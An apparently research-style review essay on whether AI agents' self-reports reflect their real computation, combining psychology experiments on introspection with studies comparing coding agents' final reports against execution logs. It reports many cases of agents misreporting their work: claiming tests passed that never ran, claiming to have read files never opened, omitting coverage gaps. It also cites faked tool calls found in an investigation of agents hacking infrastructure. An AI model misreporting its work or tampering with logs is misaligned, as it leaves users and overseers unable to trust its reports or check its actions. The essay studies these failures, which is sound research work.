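# Construct validity of AI agents' self-reports: telling reports of real computation from plausible explanations

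## What a self-report is supposed to measure

A self-report is a statement a system makes about its own actions, reasons, internal states or dispositions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares one such statement with a trace of the model's actual calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit, but when researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1. AI systems now produce self-reports constantly, and people rely on them. A developer may read an agent's summary of its work and decide on that basis not to check the code.

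In psychology, a construct is the unobserved thing that a measurement, such as a questionnaire, is supposed to capture. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the measurement that way. For an AI agent's self-report, the construct is some part of the agent's actual processing. We can ask whether the report describes that processing accurately without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

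### From text to activations, and from models to agents

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then recalculates these lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The intermediate numbers are called activations, or hidden states, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain. The model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

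A model produces both an answer and a later explanation of that answer through this loop. While writing the explanation, it can still use activations it computed for the earlier text. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of the numbers models give when a user asks them to rate their own states, points out this route but found no strong evidence that the models it tested used it. An informed explanation is therefore possible in principle but not guaranteed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the architecture warrants when it concludes from the loop that a model has no access to the process behind its outputs, and that its explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection.

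The model will almost certainly give a fluent explanation, however. Developers train it to predict an enormous body of human writing, which includes many examples of people explaining themselves, such as worked sums, apologies, and programmers' notes on why they changed a line. A model that predicts such text well can also produce it. Anthropic suggests that the model in the addition example may have learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide, and arrived at a different method from the one it describes.

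An agent is a language model plus surrounding code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model calls for, such as a web search or a file edit, and feeds the results back. This lets the system reason, act and observe repeatedly without a person directing each step. The harness can also record every tool call as it happens. This execution log matters for what follows because the model does not write it. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' sessions on GitHub, contains 28,487,431 tool calls, including file edits, shell commands and comments that agents posted on the site.

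### Four kinds of report

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose program kept failing because its database lacked certain tables. A coding agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before the program's indexers look for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the developer objected. It then found that the routine discarded every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment.

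The agent's sentence described what it had done. In the same session, it could also have made other kinds of statements about itself. The top row of the table paraphrases the real report, and the other rows are invented examples.

| Kind of report | Example from the database repair | Construct | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What I did | "I added the calls, so the tables will exist" | The agent's actions and their results | The execution log, the files, the database itself |
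| Why I did it | "I put the calls there because your error message mentioned the indexers" | The causes that produced the choice | Whether the choice changes when the supposed cause changes |
| What state I am in | "I am fairly confident that this works" | A state of the model at that moment | Activations that researchers have measured or deliberately altered |
| What I tend to do | "I run the tests before I report a fix" | A disposition | Behaviour over many sessions |

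Reports of actions can be checked more directly than other self-reports, but not completely. A log shows that a command ran, but not always whether it achieved its purpose. Yang and colleagues compared 395 disputed claims with the agents' records and left 56 unresolved because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work.

The log does not record the agent's reasons. The agent may have chosen that spot because of the error message or because a comment in the file suggested it, and the tool calls would look the same either way. To find out, an experimenter has to run the task again with a counterfactual input, such as the same file without the comment, and see whether the calls change.

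Internal states are difficult to interpret. Researchers can record every activation in a model, but they still have to decide which pattern counts as confidence, for example, and they may decide wrongly. Claims about dispositions have to be checked against many observations, since one session in which an agent skipped the tests does not refute its claim that it usually runs them.

### Evidence without a final criterion

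Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what investigators should establish about a test before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the committee's main new idea, construct validation. Some tests have an obvious criterion. For example, an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks wants the scores to predict something useful on the job, and can check whether they do by correlating the two. Construct validation is for tests of qualities such as anxiety or hostility, which have no agreed standard to correlate the scores with.

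Their example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X could instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at the news. The two interpretations can be tested where they predict different results. X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (.45), with how badly painful shocks disrupt the student's thinking (.55) and with an existing anxiety scale (.68). It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, although it should if it measured ambition. These results support the anxiety interpretation because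 any of them could have gone against it.

Cronbach and Meehl called the set of laws that connects a construct to other constructs, and at some points to things one can observe, a nomological network. When a prediction from the network fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be mistaken, or the experiment may have been flawed, and the failure alone doesn't show which. A successful prediction doesn't prove the construct correct. They wrote that a construct is "at best adopted", and the sensible aim is to estimate a degree of validity.

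The criterion used to check a measure can also be wrong. Suppose a researcher checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learns that the psychiatrist rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. That rating may be no better than the test. The same is true of a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to estimate a property such as confidence from a model's activations. If the probe disagrees with the model's stated confidence, either could be wrong.

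Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered a retest after a deliberate intervention more powerful than one after whatever happened to occur in between. The interventions available in people are crude. Cronbach and Meehl cite a maze test on which patients did worse after brain operations. In a language model, an experimenter can change chosen activations and leave the input text unchanged. The 1955 paper also states that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". An agent might list its file edits without a mistake and still be very unreliable about its reasons, so good evidence for one kind of report does not validate the others.

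### Why consistency is not enough

A model's self-report can be consistent without being valid. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible. Asking a model the same question twice uses nearly identical methods, so consistent answers show only that the self-report is reliable. Validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible, and a measure that shows such agreement has convergent validity.

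A self-report measure also needs discriminant validity, meaning it must not agree too closely with measures of things it is supposed to differ from. Campbell and Fiske cite an example that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike discussed in 1920, in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at .63 with ratings of their voices, probably because a general impression of each teacher influenced both. Such an impression is a confound, a factor other than the construct that could produce the same scores. For language models, an obvious candidate is the helpful, careful character that developers train them to present. A model that describes itself as cautious, honest and modest may only be describing that character.

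A model that always gave the carry-the-1 account would be perfectly reliable but always wrong. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The models' self-descriptions were very stable, with correlations of at least .965 between runs. Human raters judged samples of the same models' behaviour. Averaged over five traits, the self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at .09, with a confidence interval of −.07 to .18, which allows at most a weak average relation. Unreliable raters cannot easily explain the gap, because the human ratings agreed reasonably well (.51) with ratings from a separate panel of AI judges.

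Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency can lower validity. If every item on a questionnaire measures the same trained self-presentation, the items will agree closely with one another, but their agreement is not evidence about behaviour.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes a similar distinction for explanations of AI systems. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. The carry-the-1 account is highly plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this combination may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a sensible explanation, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

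Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by rating explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Explanations can also help people without being faithful, so measuring their usefulness does not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

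There is reason to expect language models' explanations to be more plausible than faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that developers optimise these models for coherent and helpful responses, and they cite studies in which readers found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. Faithfulness is still a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. Cronbach and Meehl gave much the same advice about tests.

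### Dependence or inference

Two hypotheses could explain a convincing self-report. Under the first, dependence, the report depends causally on the internal state it describes, so changing the state would change the report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls this condition grounding. Under the second, inference, the model composes the report from material available to anyone, namely the text of the conversation and general theories, learned in training, about how people and language models behave.

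Under dependence, the agent's statement "I am fairly confident that this works" in the database repair would vary with something in the activations that encodes how sure the model is. Under inference, the agent produces the statement because programmers who have just made a sensible-looking change tend to write something similar. The words are the same in both cases, so *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation, a false account of oneself given without awareness that it is made up.

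A self-report can be true even when the model inferred it. A model that writes "I sometimes get long multiplications wrong" may well be right, but it could have learned this from published work on language models. An agent can summarize its edits correctly just because the tool calls are still in its input, where any reader could find them. A report that does depend on the model's computation can still be false, much as a fuel gauge wired to the oil tank tracks a real quantity but misleads the driver.

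Accuracy alone therefore cannot decide between the hypotheses. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own hidden states. The models did well, but simple classifiers that received only the input text's initial encoding did about as well, so the models' success gave no evidence of special access to those states.

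Researchers can distinguish a report that depends on the model's internal state from one inferred from the public text only when the text does not reveal that state. If an experimenter alters the activations but not the text, a report that depends on the altered state should change, whereas a report inferred from the text should not. If the model's reports are inferred, another system given the same text and the same record of the model's past behaviour should describe the model about as well as the model describes itself. Any consistent advantage for the model would point to knowledge that, in the words of *Looking Inward*, "is not contained in or inferable from training data".

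## What experiments on people showed about explaining oneself

Psychologists compared people's self-reports with outsiders' guesses decades before researchers did the same with language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people can easily answer questions such as "Why do you like him?" because they usually judge what would be a plausible cause of the behaviour, rather than observing or remembering the mental process behind it. This is the human counterpart of the inference hypothesis for language models.

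### Explanations that left out the cause

In two studies presented as consumer surveys, Nisbett and Wilson asked passers-by in shops to pick the best-quality article from a row of four. One study used four different nightgowns (378 people) and the other used four identical pairs of nylon stockings (52 people). Both groups heavily favored the right-most article, and people chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly. The researchers found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to manipulate the garments' smell.

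In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people could not find the hardest solution, tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he wandered around the room, and people then typically found the answer within 45 seconds. When he asked how the idea had come to them, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Even those reports may not have come from remembering what the moving cord did. When Maier first gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord, all of them credited that hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

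The placebo study is weaker evidence. In 1966 Nisbett and Schachter gave some subjects a pill, told them it would cause palpitations, tremor and butterflies in the stomach, and then gave them electric shocks of increasing strength. These subjects tolerated four times as much current as subjects who could blame only the shocks for such symptoms. In interviews afterwards, only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical subject said that building radios as a teenager might have got them used to shocks. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, subjects tended to say that many people probably reasoned that way, but that they themselves had not. The interviews were few and unpublished, and the process that the subjects failed to recognise was the researchers' own theory. Nisbett and Wilson replied that, whatever the process was, something about the pill instructions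 had changed the subjects' behaviour, and the subjects left it out of their explanations.

In the word-pair study, 81 students memorised pairs of words that were meant to prompt certain answers later. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight prompts worked, and on average they doubled the frequency of the target answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Some of them may have been right. If 10% of students say "Tide" without the prompt and 20% with it, about half of the prompted students who said it would have said it anyway, and the experiment can't show which ones.

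People also credited causes that had no detectable effect. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a passage about the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who read the passage said it increased the impact. Students who read the scene without the passage predicted that it would have nearly the same effect.

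### Observers who gave the same answers

This agreement between people who had an experience and people who only imagined it became Nisbett and Wilson's central evidence. They took the logic from the psychologist Daryl Bem, who argued in 1967 that if subjects' reports do not differ from observers' reports, we need not suppose that the subjects draw on "a fount of privileged knowledge". When outsiders heard a description of the word-pair study, their guesses about which pairs would work correlated positively with the students' reports, but the guesses and the reports both correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' real effects.

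Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the fullest version of the comparison. Their subjects read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors independently: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it described excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the subject expected to meet her. Subjects rated the woman on four qualities and then reported how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw a file, answered one-line questions, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would influence their liking for that person. The true effect of a factor was the difference in average ratings between subjects for whom it was present and those for whom it was absent.

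| Rating | Correlation of subjects' reports with observers' predictions | Correlation of subjects' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |

On liking, sympathy and flexibility, subjects and observers tied because both were inaccurate. Subjects could have done much better than observers on these ratings, so their failure to do so is evidence against their having used private information. The tie on intelligence, where observers scored .98 against the true effects, is harder to interpret. Most people know that academic credentials are supposed to affect judgements of intelligence, so a subject with perfect introspection would have agreed with an observer who simply applied that rule. The intelligence result does show that an accurate report is not evidence of introspective access if outsiders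 can match it. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed crediting people with awareness of a cause only when their reports are more accurate than those of observers given a general description of the situation.

These correlations call for some caution because each compares averages over only five factors. By the usual formula, a correlation of .11 over five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.86 to .90. Averages also hide differences between individuals. If the spilled coffee put one reader off and charmed another, and both reported this correctly, neither the average effect nor the average report would show it.

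### What the critics disputed

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found what they considered clear evidence that subjects had access to their mental processes. They also argued that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had stated their position so that no result could refute it.

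The text of the 1977 paper supports part of that last charge. Nisbett and Wilson attributed correct reports to theories that happened to be right. When a person's report is more accurate than an observer's, they attributed the advantage to private knowledge of "content", such as what the person was attending to or intending, rather than knowledge of the process. If both explanations are allowed, it is hard to say what result would count as evidence of access to a process.

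Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the data did not hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest to subjects what answer is wanted. They also considered the similarity between subjects' and observers' reports a confounded test. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded some of this, acknowledging that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that readers might have said the crib passage affected them because the question implied that it mattered.

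*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, distinguishes a decision process from the psychological causes of that process, and argues that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this view, a shopper who overlooks the effect of position has not necessarily introspected badly. Even if this is right, the shopper's explanation for choosing the right-most pair was still wrong.

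### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended verbal reports by asking what a person could have in memory when questioned. In their model, people can report information they attended to, most easily while it is still in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items. A person multiplying 17 by 45 mentally can say intermediate results such as 315 aloud, but the same person retrieves the sum of 3 and 4 directly and has no steps to report. With enough practice, people also carry out longer procedures automatically and can no longer report the steps.

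People who think aloud only voice what they are already attending to, which may slow them down a little but should not change how they solve the problem. When they are asked for an explanation, they may need information they never attended to, and then they have to infer it. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that subjects could not have answered some of the questions in the 1977 review from memory. For example, subjects who took more shock than average had no memory of the comparison with other subjects, because it had played no part in their thinking. The wording of a question also matters. A person who says "yes" to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" may be guessing, so an unprompted description of pursuing X is stronger evidence.

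Reports made during a task were largely accurate in the experiments Ericsson and Simon reviewed. In a card-sorting study with 34,408 trials, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11, although someone who has just announced a rule has a reason to follow it. Ericsson and Simon also noticed that everyone in Maier's study who described reaching the pendulum solution in more than one step reported the hint, a detail that had been neglected. Those who didn't report the hint described the solution as arriving all at once.

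The disagreement is partly about how soon experimenters questioned people. Nisbett and Wilson said experimenters had usually asked immediately, often within seconds. Ericsson and Simon thought the delay in most of the studies was long enough for the relevant information to have left short-term memory, but admitted they could only speculate about what the subjects had attended to. A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before an answer, so its timing resembles that of thinking aloud. But the case for trusting thinking aloud rests on a theory of human memory, and applying it to a model would require separate evidence.

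### Explaining a choice that one did not make

Some failures occur even when people explain a choice right after making it. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials they secretly swapped it for the other one by sleight of hand. Most people failed to notice the switch, which is called choice blindness, and many went on to explain a choice they had never made. A man who had pointed to a dark-haired woman might say that he preferred blondes. In interviews afterwards, 84% said that they would have noticed such a switch. The effect also appeared in a supermarket, where shoppers explained why they preferred a jam while tasting the one they had rejected.

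Here the experimenters knew which choice each person had made, so they did not have to estimate an influence from group averages. The results suggest that people combine internal evidence with external feedback. Those who noticed the switch must have kept some memory of the face they chose, while the others seem to have accepted the photograph they were shown as evidence of their choice. Consistent with this account, Henkel and Mather later found that false reminders easily convinced people they had chosen a different option, and that people's memories then favoured whichever option they believed they had chosen.

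### People who knew their own weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, obtained much better reports. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical homes, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Another group chose between real films. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered and whether they had used shortcuts, such as basing a choice on one attribute alone.

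To score these reports, the researchers inferred each person's weights from their choices. The fullest model they fitted gives every option a value V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉, where each x is the option's score on an attribute and each w is the weight the person puts on that attribute. The person is more likely to choose the option with the higher V. Simpler models put all the weight on one attribute, weight the included attributes equally, or use only which option is better on each attribute. Only 40% of these participants used the full sum, although much of the earlier research had assumed that everybody did.

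The weights people reported and those inferred from their choices correlated at an average of .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages for homes were still .75 and .82 without them. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was .44. Participants knew less about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% identified the full combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% by chance.

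The researchers then showed each new observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about .63 for homes and .32 for films, well below the participants' .80 and .57. By the 1977 standard, this gap is evidence of awareness, and the comparison was harder because these observers could study the choices themselves.

Accurate reports still do not prove introspection, because a participant might have already known that small homes bother them and reported that without observing the decision. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, since experience with choosing homes or films did not predict accuracy, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were describing. They suggest altering people's choice process in a way they could not predict, then checking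 whether their reports change to match. Researchers can do this more directly with language models by training them to use particular attribute weights.

A student thesis by Farber (2026) found contrary evidence. Among 471 people choosing between foods, only 12.9% gave top rankings that matched those implied by their choices. However, each person made only 27 choices among foods with nine attributes, and simulations by Morris and colleagues indicated that measuring an individual's weights accurately requires many trials. Some of the mismatches may therefore be due to errors in the inferred rankings.

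### When to expect accurate reports

The accurate reports about homes are compatible with the inaccurate ones about stockings. Size and traffic appeared in a labelled table, and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Position in a row had no label, and few people would think of it as a reason to like a stocking. Nisbett and Wilson predicted accurate reports when the real cause comes easily to mind and seems plausible, and when there are few other plausible causes. They expected people to overlook the order of presentation, comparisons with what came just before, and events that didn't happen. They also expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passed. Under Ericsson and Simon's model, a question about a specific recent episode should produce more accurate reports than one about how a person generally does things.

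Expertise can make people's reports more accurate without improving their introspection. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could state, with some accuracy, how much weight they gave to different indicators, but Nisbett and Wilson suspected that they were reciting rules from their training. If so, a stockbroker might describe a colleague's weights just as well. Confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether a report is accurate. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to feel most certain when a cause was salient and plausible, whether or not it had influenced them. Morris and colleagues found that people's scores on questionnaires about self-insight did not predict how accurate their reports were.

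Three methods from these experiments can also be used with language models. The first is to manipulate the cause. In the word-pair study, some students had not learned the relevant pair, and without them as a comparison the study could not have detected an influence that students did not report. The second is to score reports against a ground truth, preferably for each individual, as the switched photographs allowed. The third is to ask observers the same questions. What the observers see determines what the comparison can rule out. When they see only one-line descriptions, as in the Nisbett and Bellows study, the comparison tests whether general theories of behaviour are enough to produce the same answers. Showing them the full record of choices also tests whether people could have worked out their reasons by watching what they did.

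## Agents' reports checked against their action logs

Researchers can compare an agent's final message with its execution log across thousands of real sessions, looking for work the agent left out or made up.

### How much of the work a report mentions

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset contributed by developers who install a tool that logs their work with coding agents. For each session, the researchers looked for a plan the agent had stated, the log of what it did, and its final message to the developer, which they treated as its self-report. A language model split the plans into single steps and the reports into single claims.

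Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim matches) / (all logged actions)

In the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable report, the average report omitted 90.6% of the logged actions.

Most of this result follows from how long the sessions were relative to the reports. The matching procedure let each claim count for at most one action, so an agent that wrote "I renamed the function in all twelve files" would get credit for only one edit. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A four-claim report on a 59-action session cannot have an omission below 1 − 4/59 = .932, however good it is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a median omission of .949, which is what that report would score if three of its four claims matched different actions. They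 acknowledge that length accounts for part of the result, but not that it accounts for most of it.

They also gave a model each report without the log and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored the lists by F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of logged actions that were listed. The median was .143. This low score again mostly reflects how short the lists were compared with the logs, since a list of four actions, all correct, would score .127 against a log of 59 actions, and a list of five would score .156.

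A developer doesn't want to read about all 59 actions, so neither measure shows whether a summary is good. A more useful measure would be how often reports leave out something the developer needed to know. For example, 1,148 of the tool calls matched patterns for irreversible commands such as recursive deletions and forced pushes, and researchers could count how many of those the reports mentioned.

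### Reports that resemble the plan

The study's second finding is that reports drift toward the stated plan when the agent departs from it. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It then reads two files, edits one and stops, but reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduce all three records to sequences of action types and compare them by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. With P for the plan, L for the log, R for the report and vertical bars for the length of a sequence:

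divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

In the example, two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. A positive repair value means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair was zero, so reports were not generally skewed towards the plan. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation .55), and controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed this relationship.

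Part of this relationship is built into the definitions. When divergence is zero, the whole plan appears in order in the log. The report must then share with the log anything it shares with the plan, so repair cannot be positive. In general, repair cannot exceed divergence × |P| / |R|, which rises with divergence. Some positive correlation could therefore appear even if the plan had no influence on the report, and controlling for length doesn't remove it. Researchers could get a better baseline by pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session and measuring how much of the correlation remains. Until someone does that, the drift is a reasonable hypothesis, but its support is weaker than the correlation suggests.

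### When a language model does the checking

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had also hoped to measure how many claims were false. If a claim named a file or command, simple rules could match it to the log. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged most of the rest. To test the model, the researchers coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the model on 55. Given how often each used the label "supported", about 45 agreements would be expected by chance.

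The judge's errors mostly favoured the agent. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder rejected, but rejected only 7 of the 36 that the human accepted. One rejected claim was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them. Another was that the agent had pushed its changes, but the log contained no push.

The hand coding may also be an imperfect standard. When the researchers first allowed a middle category, "partial", 77% of the judgements fell into it, so some of the later disagreement may be about how much support is enough. They drew no conclusions from the judge's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, and the estimate can't be taken as a rate of false reporting.

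A language model can find unfaithful claims much better with a more specific procedure. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and checks each one for known kinds of error, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of the code. It found 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and the annotators had marked 91% of the claims it flagged. When the researchers gave the same model the same records and only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of the marked claims.

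### Errors in developers' sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. Developers can only object to errors they notice, so this figure doesn't measure how often reports are wrong. The share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the rise was not statistically significant when command-line and code-editor sessions were analyzed separately. The overall rise may partly reflect a shift toward command-line agents, which drew more of these complaints.

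Yang and colleagues randomly sampled one report per session, instead of relying on complaints, and checked each report against the earlier records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after developers challenged them, and 69% of these claims overstated what the work had achieved.

Many of the errors were in reports of work the agents had really done. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the new version had not yet started, and the health check had passed on the previous one. Another agent reported that its fix was already in a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project), but that pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. Checking only whether the agents had run the commands would not have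 caught either error.

The errors also tend to overstate what the agent did. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but it had never run that version of the program. Purely random carelessness should sometimes make an agent understate its work. The sample is small, though, and a report of partial completion is easier to get right than a claim that everything works.

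### Claims to have read files that the agent never opened

In real sessions it is often unclear what the agent should have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more controlled test, OverclaimBench. Each of its five tasks asks an agent to review a large set of files, write a short brief and say how it scoped the review. One task is a security audit of a billing service with 100 files, and another is to vet 240 mathematical proofs. Each set of files contains one to four planted defects. All the files in a task fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of each of the eight proprietary models tested, so running out of room does not obviously explain any skipped files.

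An agent counts as having touched a file if a tool call returns at least one line from it that occurs in no other file. A search that returns one such line is enough, but a listing of the file's name is not. This standard is generous to the agent. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of the lines, and its statement that it had read all 240 did not count against it.

If the agent left any file untouched, a language model read the agent's final message, its saved report and a list of the untouched files, then chose one of three verdicts. Smyth and colleagues use "omission" for a report that fails to disclose a gap, while Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use it for the share of actions a report doesn't mention.

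| Verdict | Meaning | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | Some text from every file reached the agent | 366 | 32.4% |
| Admission | The report discloses that coverage was incomplete | 152 | 76.8% |
| Omission | The report neither discloses the gap nor explicitly claims full coverage | 213 | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | The report explicitly and falsely claims full coverage | 409 | 58.2% |

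Twelve models produced 1,140 runs, and 67.9% of them were incomplete. Of the incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in an overclaim or an omission, both of which Smyth and colleagues call misleading. In the most extreme example they give, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. A report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 told the user in one run that it had left 113 proofs in one folder unread and called them the main gap in its review.

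Counting only explicit falsehoods would make some models look much better than others. Grok 4.6 overclaimed in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but another 54 were omissions. Opus 5 overclaimed in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and had no omissions.

Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). The misses depended on what the agents had read, because they reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had reached them and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim itself did not cause the misses, since agents that admitted gaps missed even more. Overclaiming does harm because it gives the user no warning to check what the agent had not read.

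Smyth and colleagues ran the language-model judge eight times on each incomplete run, and it gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of them. As with questionnaires, this establishes reliability but not validity, though the judge had an easier task than the one in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study because it was given the files the agent had not touched. The rates of the behaviour apply to demanding tasks. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

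The method also depends on a trustworthy log, and an agent may be able to tamper with a log even if it doesn't write it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked infrastructure at the company Hugging Face. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

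### Results from newer models

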